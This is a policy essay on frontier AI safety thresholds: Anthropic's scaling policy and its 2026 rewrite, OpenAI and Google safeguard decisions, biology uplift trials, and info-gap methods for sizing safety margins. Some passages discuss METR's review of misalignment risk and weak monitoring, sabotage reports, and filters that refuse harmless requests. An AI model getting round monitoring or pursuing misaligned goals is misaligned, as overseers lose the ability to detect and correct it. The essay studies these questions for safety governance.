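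Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and stayed under the older protections. The rule could therefore distinguish two models of the same generation without a unit for measuring capability. But this was an easy test, because work on the newer protections was well under way before the rule required them. Anthropic had already decided, after its previous model, to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary.

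A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post from 2025, asked how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. For a customer, there is hardly any difference. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold, but it extended them to other models instead. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published nine months later, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model still under the older protections.

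### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use websites, run commands and connect to a user's files. The company treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without thorough safeguards. These included refusing requests that might help a weapon-maker and flagging suspicious ones for experts, so some biologists and students with innocent questions were presumably refused or flagged too.

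It is less clear what had changed. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. The new tools may have made similar knowledge more useful, or OpenAI may have become stricter about the evidence needed to rule out a danger. Either change would be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which it was without a stated standard.

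*ChatGPT Agent* also called on OpenAI to state whether it had put its High security controls in place, though it noted that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Outsiders can't see how well a company guards its weights, whereas users notice when a filter refuses them. This is a general weakness of the rule, because treating a model as dangerous is only as cautious as the safeguards that follow. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more positive and held up OpenAI's classification as an example for other developers. In August OpenAI applied the same reasoning, in almost the same words, to its GPT-5 reasoning model.

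That month, Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, before releasing it to paying subscribers. Google reported that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had not established whether it had also reached the critical level above that threshold. Google also reported that the model was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse harmless requests, though the safeguards may not have caused all of the increase. Google had a positive test result, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI acted mainly because they lacked a convincing negative one.

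### What a laboratory trial could settle

Some of the missing evidence arrived in February 2026, when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught them the techniques, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

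Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Few people finished, so the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether this clears the models depends on what a developer had to show. If "significantly help" means tripling a novice's chances, the trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not, but if it means doubling them, the trial can't rule it out. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%, which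 is too high for a developer that had to show no benefit at all and too low for a critic who had to prove a benefit to the usual 95% standard.

The results of computer-based tests were much more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology skills, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The laboratory trial is the closer proxy for making a weapon and probably deserves more weight, but it covered only models from mid-2025.

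### The research threshold and the 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic had to apply the rule to a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

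Conceding the point would have required little extra work. The policy would have called for Level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. The sabotage report Anthropic published that day covered much of the same ground. The next thresholds were far more demanding. They concerned models that could dramatically speed up AI progress or substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected them to require protection against theft by states.

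Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Its announcement described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether it has passed. The company had taken precautions in such cases, but its own doubts weakened its case for asking competitors and governments to act too. It had met the requirements of Level 3 alone and at reasonable cost. It feared that meeting those of higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited the think tank RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

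Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it estimates the remaining risk, given the models' abilities and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The burden of proof is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic commits to delaying development only when it clearly leads its competitors or when it has strong evidence that they can all make strong arguments for the safety of their own most capable models.

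The first report rated the risk low or very low in all four of its categories, with "substantial uncertainty" about novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old rule, enough uncertainty about a threshold was a reason to add safeguards, but in the risk report it qualifies an estimate without requiring any particular action.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old rule had worked where its goal was ambitious but achievable. Without a rule like it, he thought, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. But he saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states within about two years without pausing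 development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

He also argued that a pause in the zone of ambiguity would persuade no one. More than nine months after Anthropic activated Level 3, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expected that if Anthropic had stopped development without such evidence, it would have looked alarmist while its rivals carried on.

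Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he expected people to assess risk more candidly once the answer could no longer do such damage.

Critics expect companies to do the wrong thing when it matters, and want commitments that are hard to escape because vague ones leave room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky called this fair as far as it goes, but replied that rigid commitments can also force a company into bad decisions. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises and was more troubled that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for pressing governments to regulate. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its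 constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Karnofsky is probably right that the penalty distorted judgment. But the rule was meant to make a company act against its commercial interest when it was unsure, and that protection is lost without the penalty. Much then depends on whether outsiders can check the risk reports.

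### METR's review and the acceleration threshold

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

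A best guess that the risk is low would not have satisfied the 2024 rule, which required a demonstration. METR's agreement also rests largely on the inability argument, so the basis for it will weaken as models become more capable unless the safeguards become more convincing.

A month later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met one of its higher thresholds, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, one way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If effective compute normally grew 9x in a year, for example, a doubled rate would mean 81x. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from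 current models. Five days before the filing, METR had estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was already about twice as fast as before.

Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for an observation, and it suits a danger that may arrive between two tests. It also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company would be more candid if less depended on the answer. The declaration commits Anthropic to an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and omits significant information. It doesn't commit the company to stop, although the policy promises to "strongly consider" pausing where that would make its models safer. A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic declared the threshold early because doing so no longer required much of the company.

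### Whether the rule survives its own cost

The rule was conservative in 2025. Three companies added safeguards they could not prove were necessary, and the laboratory trial that followed gave them no strong reason to think they had been wrong. But the safeguards were affordable, and Anthropic's were nearly ready.

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. Still, relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

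The rule is harder to follow at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic rewrote it before having to apply it there. Some loosening is defensible. If a false alarm means a few percent more computation, a missed catastrophe may be a thousand times as bad, and a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous justifies acting. If a false alarm means a pause of several years, the ratio might be ten, and a developer could tolerate a 9% chance. But a company will tend to count all of its own lost revenue and only part of the risk to the public, so it will adopt the looser standard too soon.

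Developers can sometimes follow the rule even when it is very disruptive. When OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous hacking ability in Astra in August 2026, it paused internal work that didn't meet its new security rules, and further tests confirmed the ability within a month. A precaution is easier to keep up when tests can soon settle the doubt. In biology, doubt about whether models are dangerous has lasted more than a year, and a developer facing a years-long pause on the same terms would have little prospect of a test to end it.

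These are only a few cases, but they suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Under a single threshold, a developer that can't rule out a danger must apply either all the safeguards or none. Anthropic's current policy mentions the alternative of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A company could then admit doubt without having to pause, and would have less reason to explain the doubt away.

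## The argument that a margin without a validated model is arbitrary

A company that adds earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards still has to decide where to put them. A sceptic can object that any position is arbitrary, because nobody knows how large an error the distance has to cover. The objection has three premises:

1. A margin is conservative only if it is larger than the error it has to cover.
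2. Only a validated capability model can show how large that error is.
3. Nobody has such a model for frontier AI.

If all three are true, nobody can show that any chosen margin is conservative.

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supply much of the evidence for this argument. Tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a group of buffer overflow flaws, which are programming errors that let an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. Google researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A developer with a warning line at 50% would have believed it had a margin of 45 points, but better software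 alone raised the score by at least 66.

Forecasts about future models are harder still. A buffer assumes that models acquire some simpler warning ability well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, wrote that no method could predict the size of this gap, or even whether it exists. They quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called predicting the next model's abilities "a fun guessing game". They accepted that some abilities may predictably come before others, and expected a model to learn basic programming before it could hide a back door in complicated software. But they didn't think anyone could rigorously justify the general assumption that warning abilities must come before dangerous ones.

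### Reasons for a margin besides covering errors

The premise that a conservative margin must exceed the error is nearly true by definition. But developers also have reasons to keep a margin besides covering the error, and some of these hold even if the guess about the error is wrong.

One reason for a margin is that safeguards take months to build, so a developer would want early warning even with perfect tests. But any error reduces that warning. If Anthropic's 6x buffer had been wrong by a factor of 3, the true distance would have been 2x. At the company's estimated growth rate of 35x a year, six months of warning would have shrunk to a little over two. If the buffer had been wrong by more than a factor of 6, there would have been no warning. So a developer that wants a margin to gain time still needs some idea of how large the error could be.

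A margin can also hold a company to a decision. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of setting risk limits in advance is that they prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A developer that commits before training to act at a score of 45% can't so easily decide afterwards that 55% was fine. The commitment is useful even if 45% isn't the right figure, just as a spending limit protects an auction bidder who has only a rough idea of what a painting is worth.

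Rivals can use a common margin to coordinate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ so much, and depend so often on private tests, that one company can adopt weaker conditions while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. The others then face pressure to weaken theirs. The paper proposes a common minimum that any company could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) also proposes shared standards, including limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

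Companies can follow a shared number before anyone proves it right, but they have to agree on what to measure. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then compare the totals with and without AI. Their baseline estimate is $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. If companies agreed to act when a model would add 1% to the baseline, the limit would be $5 billion on the central estimate, between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval, and $166 million if they used the reported losses.

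Anterola and colleagues describe most of their other inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biology too limited to support any number. They were more successful with AI that speeds up AI research. They propose to measure the rate of progress there and check whether a new model breaks the trend.

If all developers use the same limit and it is set too high, they will all stop too late, much as one wrong physical constant would make every warhead of a given type fail.

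### Past errors and large distances

The premise that only a validated model can show the size of the error is too strong. An insurer doesn't need a theory of fire to know how often houses burn down. Similarly, a developer could record how wrong its past forecasts were and set the margin above the worst of them. (Info-gap analysis and structured expert judgment are two other methods that claim to do without a model.)

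Suppose a developer predicted how well each of its last five models would do on a harmless exercise, and its worst underestimate was 12 points. If the next error is as likely as any of the past five to be the largest, a margin of 12 points has a one in six chance of being too small. With *n* past errors, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). A developer would need 19 past models to reduce it to 5%, and 99 to reach 1%. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that no such track record existed, and that there might not be many generations of models before dangerous ones arrived.

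The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024. If a developer's forecasts had matched the earlier trend perfectly, it would have recorded no errors until then, but the next year's rise would have been 1.9 times its forecast.

A sceptic could fairly reply that a long enough record would itself be a validated model, since it is a procedure that someone has checked against outcomes. That reply keeps the premise, but only by counting any well-tested rule of thumb as a model. The argument would then depend on whether anyone has such a rule for dangerous abilities.

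The forecasting records that exist show large errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, and subject experts had given 24.6%. Across all the tournament's topics, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

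Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on biology tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Forecasts of practical help, by contrast, were too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only about 5% did. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

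A developer looking at the virology test would widen its margin, while one looking at the laboratory trial might narrow it. The record has to cover the ability that the margin protects against, but evidence on practical help with weapons is scarce. The wider record is also poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that few systems had data on both resources and capabilities, that some benchmarks had changed scale between versions, and that many of the observations came from a small number of sources.

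A very large distance is the other possible substitute for a model. If the margin is many times larger than any plausible error, nobody needs to know the error exactly. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 scored only about 7 points above random guessing on the MMLU exam questions. Suppose such a model were 1,000x below the level of concern in effective compute, and the best guess at the error were 5x. That guess could be too low by a factor of 200 before the margin failed. With a 6x margin, it could be too low by a factor of only 1.2.

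Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by testing models on component skills and on easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the hard version when it evidently already had most of the ability it needed, so a low score there isn't enough to show that a model is far from danger. A model that also fails the easy versions is much more likely to be.

They thought inability arguments could be very strong, but rated them weak for more powerful systems, because AI able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. In March 2024 they wrote that AI systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. Fourteen months later, Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has since confirmed one in Astra.

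The argument from a very large distance therefore no longer works for the strongest models in biology or hacking. It still works for much weaker models and for dangers where even the strongest models fail easy versions of the task.

### Whether scaling laws predict dangerous abilities

Scaling laws seem to contradict the premise that no validated model of capability exists. These formulas predict an AI model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers have tested them extensively, and a developer can use results from small models to forecast the loss of a much larger one.

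Predicting abilities requires a second step, from loss to performance on a task. In the best case, the score on a task changes linearly with perplexity or some other simple function of loss, so a developer can extend the line from small models to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On the rest, scores got worse as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

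Seemingly harmless choices could change the result. On one question-answering test, measuring perplexity on a different text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects, and the models in one had at most a billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. They also allowed that better techniques might make the predictions reliable.

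*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging. When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But every task has its own curve, some of the curves are unpredictable, and a developer that changes its training data would have to measure the curves again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can also change performance without more pretraining compute.

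Most of these studies use ordinary tasks such as reading comprehension. For a dangerous ability, a developer would also have to check the curve beyond the level of concern, where nobody wants to collect data. If the ability appears suddenly, the curve will look flat until it does.

OpenAI has published a link between loss and some dangerous abilities. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Jakub Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge at a loss below about 0.8. This is one company's observation, made after the abilities emerged. Pachocki also forecast further abilities at a lower loss but didn't say which ones, so the forecast is hard to test. There is therefore a validated model for loss, but not for dangerous abilities.

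### What the argument shows

For the strongest models, the argument largely succeeds. But it establishes only that nobody has shown a given margin to be conservative, and the margin may still be conservative. If a developer leaves a 20-point margin and the true error is 12 points, the margin is wide enough even though nobody can prove it. A critic would also need a validated model to show that 20 points was too narrow.

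Evidence can still rule out particular margins. One observed error larger than the margin shows that the margin can fail, as GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 66 points would have done for an allowance of 45. Smaller errors, however many, would not prove that a margin is wide enough. The choice is therefore arbitrary only within limits, like a voting age of 18, where 17 or 19 would do about as well but 5 would not.

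The argument also doesn't show that developers should go without a margin. Having no margin means choosing a margin of zero, which is just as unproven and almost certainly too small, because incomplete elicitation and later improvements usually put a model's real ability above its score. Anyone who wants to abolish unproven margins must also argue that they do more harm than good.

Because tests are unreliable, Barnett and Thiergart recommend red lines much more conservative than reliable tests would require. They concede that what counts as "conservative enough" may be uncertain, but they want developers to keep strictly to the lines they set until they can make a stronger and more principled case for safety. In *Declare and Justify* they also proposed that regulators could make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and halt development where the justification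 was inadequate. Anthropic removed a number in 2024 because of similar doubts about the science.

### The value of a fixed number

Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far" gives outsiders little to check. A company could instead promise to strengthen safeguards when a model passes 50% of a published set of tasks. That threshold may be badly wrong, but outsiders with access to the results could see whether the company kept its promise, whether it later raised the threshold, and whether its rivals use a lower one.

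Stating a margin as a number also lets a company keep a record of its errors. Suppose the company says that its 50% line is 6x of effective compute below the level needed to pass a harder but harmless test. When a later model passes that test, the company can see whether the distance was 6x or only 2x, and adjust its next margin. Regulators can check the toxicologists' hundredfold factor in a similar way. A company that says only "sufficiently far" has made no prediction that later results could correct.

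Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks shows what can happen when a company sets no numerical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier version of the policy, in which the company promised "ongoing assessments" of certain worrying abilities "instead of prespecifying particular thresholds". According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic handled destructive cyberattacks this way, then dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026 without ever setting a threshold. Under the earlier version, the company continued to test for these abilities, but no result committed it to stronger safeguards.

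Outsiders can check a judgment too if the company publishes its reasoning. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, which regulators would weigh alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. This would probably be better than a number alone, because experts could challenge the threat model as well as the score. But it would require competent, independent experts for every important model, while checking a number requires only a test and a comparison.

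### Objections to a fixed number

A precise number can give false assurance, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer probably did. Barnett and Thiergart warn against policies that create a false sense of security, and want such policies to acknowledge the limits of testing and require other safeguards. A company could do both and keep its number if it described the number as a convention.

A more serious problem is that a company can adjust its tests to keep a model's score below the warning line. Suppose a model passes 26 of 50 tasks, or 52%, and the warning line is 50%. If the company replaces two tasks that the model passed with two that it fails, the score falls to 48%. The company might have good reasons for the change, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did. Koessler and colleagues made a similar point about risk thresholds, which may give companies an incentive to produce artificially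 low estimates. A fixed warning line is therefore of little use without a fixed test, preferably one that an outside body keeps secret and runs itself. Even then, models eventually become too capable for the test and someone has to replace it.

A fixed number can also cause needless pauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by letting staff write new tests and resume training if the existing tests proved too conservative, but the company first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and record the change in the public policy.

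A clause like this is necessary, because an arbitrary number will sometimes stop a harmless model. But this one applied only after a test had triggered, when a pause was already costing the company money. It also relied on staff to measure a distance that Anthropic later admitted it could not predict with confidence. Barnett and Thiergart warned that companies in this position may face pressure to argue that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping. Companies could easily make that case by claiming that every margin is arbitrary. Anthropic could have reduced the temptation by requiring an outside reviewer to agree before training resumed, though this would have made every false alarm more expensive.

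## Info-gap analysis: choosing the margin that tolerates the largest error

A developer that doesn't know how wrong its estimates are can still calculate how wrong they would have to be before a given margin failed. It can then choose the margin that tolerates the largest error. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for such decisions. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, describes an info-gap as the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. He recommends the theory only for severe uncertainty, when nobody can give trustworthy probabilities, and says that people whose models are basically correct don't need it.

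### A beam with an uncertain load

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with a beam that rests on a support at each end. An engineer has an estimate of the load, but the true load may differ from it by an unknown amount at any point along the beam. The analysis has three parts:

- The system model connects the load to the outcome. Here it is the formula for the bending moment, the turning effect that bends the beam. For an even load *w* on a beam of length *L*, the greatest moment is *wL*²/8.
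- The uncertainty model is a family of nested sets of possible loads. At horizon *h*, the set contains every load that differs from the estimate by no more than *h* at any point. At *h* = 0 it contains only the estimate, and it widens as *h* grows. Nobody knows which *h* is large enough to include the true load.
- The performance requirement is that the moment must not exceed the value at which the beam fails.

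The robustness of a design is the largest *h* at which the requirement still holds for every load in the set, including the worst one. In general, let *q* be the decision, *u* the uncertain quantity, *U*(*h*) the set of possibilities at horizon *h*, *R*(*q*, *u*) the outcome and *r* the worst outcome that would be acceptable. If higher outcomes are better, then

robustness of *q* = the largest *h* for which *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(*h*).

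Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the expected load is 6 kN per metre and the beam fails at a moment of 20 kN-metres. The worst load in the set is 6 + *h* along the whole length, which gives a moment of 2 × (6 + *h*). The moment reaches 20 when *h* is 4, so the beam tolerates a load two-thirds heavier than expected.

If the engineer wanted the moment to stay below 16, the robustness would fall to 2. If the limit were 12, the moment the estimate predicts, the robustness would be zero, because any extra load would push the moment above 12. Ben-Haim finds that in every info-gap analysis, stricter requirements leave less room for error and the predicted outcome has no robustness. He therefore advises deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the design that achieves it over the widest range of errors, rather than the design with the best predicted outcome.

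### An illustration with effective compute

None of these works applies the method to safety margins for AI. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019), in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, list uses in fields from nature reserves to finance. The list includes one study of uncertainty in neural networks, but that study is not about dangerous capabilities. The case below is hypothetical and uses figures from Anthropic's policies.

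A developer keeps a buffer *B* of effective compute between its warning line and the level of concern. It repeats its tests whenever effective compute from pretraining has risen by a factor of *k*. Post-training enhancements add a further gain between tests, which the developer estimates as *g*. If the true gain is *G*, a model that tested just below the warning line can advance by a factor of *k* × *G* before its next test, so *k* × *G* must not exceed *B*.

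The estimate *g* may be wrong. Because gains multiply, it is convenient to measure the error in logarithms and let ln *G* differ from ln *g* by up to a fraction *h*. An *h* of 1 means that the logarithm could be twice as large, so an estimated gain of 1.3x could really be 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.7x. The worst gain in the set is *g* to the power 1 + *h*, and the buffer is just used up when

1 + *h* = ln(*B*/*k*) / ln *g*.

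Anthropic originally used a 6x buffer and a 4x interval, and later estimated that post-training enhancements produce gains of 3x a year, or 1.316x in three months. With these figures, the formula gives an *h* of 0.48, which means the logarithm of the gain could be 48% larger than estimated before the buffer failed. The scheme could therefore tolerate post-training gains of about 5x a year instead of the estimated 3x.

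With tests six months apart, the estimated gain is 1.73x and the formula gives a negative *h*. Ben-Haim then sets the robustness to zero, because the requirement fails even if the estimate is correct. To tolerate a gain whose logarithm is twice the estimated value, the developer would need a buffer of 4 × 1.73², or 12x, on that schedule.

| Error tolerated in the logarithm of the gain | Buffer needed, tests every three months | Buffer needed, tests every six months |
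|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3x | 6.9x |
| 50% | 6.0x | 9.1x |
| 100% | 6.9x | 12x |
| 300% | 12x | 36x |

The developer could get the same robustness by testing more often instead of enlarging the buffer, since only the ratio of *B* to *k* matters. With tests six months apart, a 6x buffer and a 2x interval tolerate a doubled logarithm, just as a 12x buffer and a 4x interval do. The larger buffer causes more false alarms, while the shorter interval requires more testing.

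A stricter requirement reduces the robustness here too. Suppose the developer tests every three months with the original 6x buffer and requires a slack of at least 1.1x when the tests first trigger. Then *h* falls from 0.48 to 0.13. If the developer requires 1.14x, the slack the estimate predicts, *h* is zero. If it requires 1.3x, enough to keep training during a month of tests, the scheme fails even when the estimate is exactly right.

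This *h* resembles the weapons laboratories' *M*/*U*. It is the margin left at the best estimate divided by the estimated gain, both measured in logarithms. The estimated gain replaces *U*, which an AI developer can't supply.

### When the buffer may be wrong too

So far the calculation has treated the 6x buffer as exact, but a fairer analysis would allow for error in both the buffer and the gain. Suppose the logarithm of the true buffer could be smaller than stated by the same fraction *h* by which the logarithm of the gain could be larger. With tests every three months, the largest tolerable *h* then falls from 0.48 to 0.06. A true buffer of 5.4x and a true gain of 1.34x, both close to the estimates, would leave no margin.

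The 12x buffer does only slightly better, tolerating an error of 18% in both logarithms with tests every six months. To tolerate 50% in both, the developer would need a stated buffer of 83x, which an error that large could shrink to about 9x. A warning line that far down would be practical only if crossing it triggered nothing more than a closer look.

The assumption that both numbers are equally uncertain is a guess. Even so, the exercise shows that the guess about the buffer matters more, because most of the robustness in the first calculation came from treating the buffer as known.

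### Choosing between two tests

The method is most useful when a developer must choose between options whose errors differ in size. Ben-Haim's example is a metal plate with a hole drilled in it, where stress concentrates around the hole's edge. The predicted stress is 2.0 times the normal level if the hole is left rough and 2.9 times if it is polished, because polishing leaves the hole not quite circular. But a rough hole may have small blemishes that increase the stress, so its prediction is less certain. The two options tolerate equally large errors when the stress limit is 3.3 times the normal level. An engineer should leave the hole rough if the limit is lower than that and polish it if the limit is higher.

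A developer might face a similar choice between an old warning test and a new one. Say it estimates that the old test triggers 6x below the level of concern and the new one 8x below. The new test has no track record, so the developer assumes its distance is more uncertain. For each unit of *h*, the estimated distance could be too large by a factor of 2 for the old test and 4 for the new one.

| Distance the developer needs | Robustness of the old test | Robustness of the new test |
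|---|---|---|
| at least 4x | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| at least 5x | 0.26 | 0.34 |

A developer that needs 4x of warning should keep the old test, and one that needs 5x should switch. A developer looking only at the estimates would switch in both cases.

### Whether info-gap is maximin under another name

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has criticised info-gap theory since 2006. His first criticism is that the theory isn't new. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, proves that the robustness function is a case of maximin, a rule for uncertain decisions associated with the mathematician Abraham Wald. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

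The proof treats the decision as a game. The decision maker picks a horizon *h*, aiming to make it as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst error within it. If that error breaks the requirement, the decision maker may not use that *h*. The best score is the largest *h* at which no error breaks the requirement, which is the info-gap robustness. Sniedovich adds that engineers have long called the same quantity the "radius of stability", meaning the smallest disturbance that makes a system unstable.

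Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replied that maximin and info-gap analysis start from different information. As he describes them, a maximin analyst knows how large the error could be and works out how bad the result would be, while an info-gap analyst knows what result would be acceptable and works out how large an error would still allow it.

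Maximin and info-gap analysis can lead to different choices. If the developer in the last example believed that the true horizon was 0.5, the worst-case distance would be 4.2x for the old test and 4x for the new one, so it would keep the old test under maximin. If it instead used info-gap analysis and needed a distance of 5x, it would choose the new test, although neither test guarantees 5x at that horizon.

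Sniedovich is right that info-gap robustness is mathematically a form of maximin, and he points out that a maximin model can include a requirement as a constraint. Ben-Haim's distinction between the two still matters in practice, because an AI developer can more easily say what it wants to avoid than set an upper limit on future capability gains.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. It considers how many animals customs officials should test in an imported herd of 250. In its model, testing 10 animals costs 81,000 units, destroying a herd costs 100,000, and letting an infection through costs 10 million. The probability that an animal is infected is small but otherwise unknown.

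Under info-gap analysis, officials who accept an expected loss of 1 million should test 4 animals, which keeps the expected loss within that limit for any infection probability up to 0.043%. Officials who accept 3 million should test 10 and can tolerate a probability up to 0.148%. Troffaes and Gosling proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an official who knew the probability was at most 0.148% and minimised the worst-case expected loss would also test 10.

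They also tried imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions and rejects an option only if another does better under all of them. With infection probabilities up to 0.148%, this left every choice from 1 to 10 animals, and the info-gap answer was the most cautious of the ten. In this problem, the assumed infection rate mattered far more than the method. A conventional analysis with a single distribution gave 10 animals when the average infection probability was 0.16%, but 2 when it was 0.02%.

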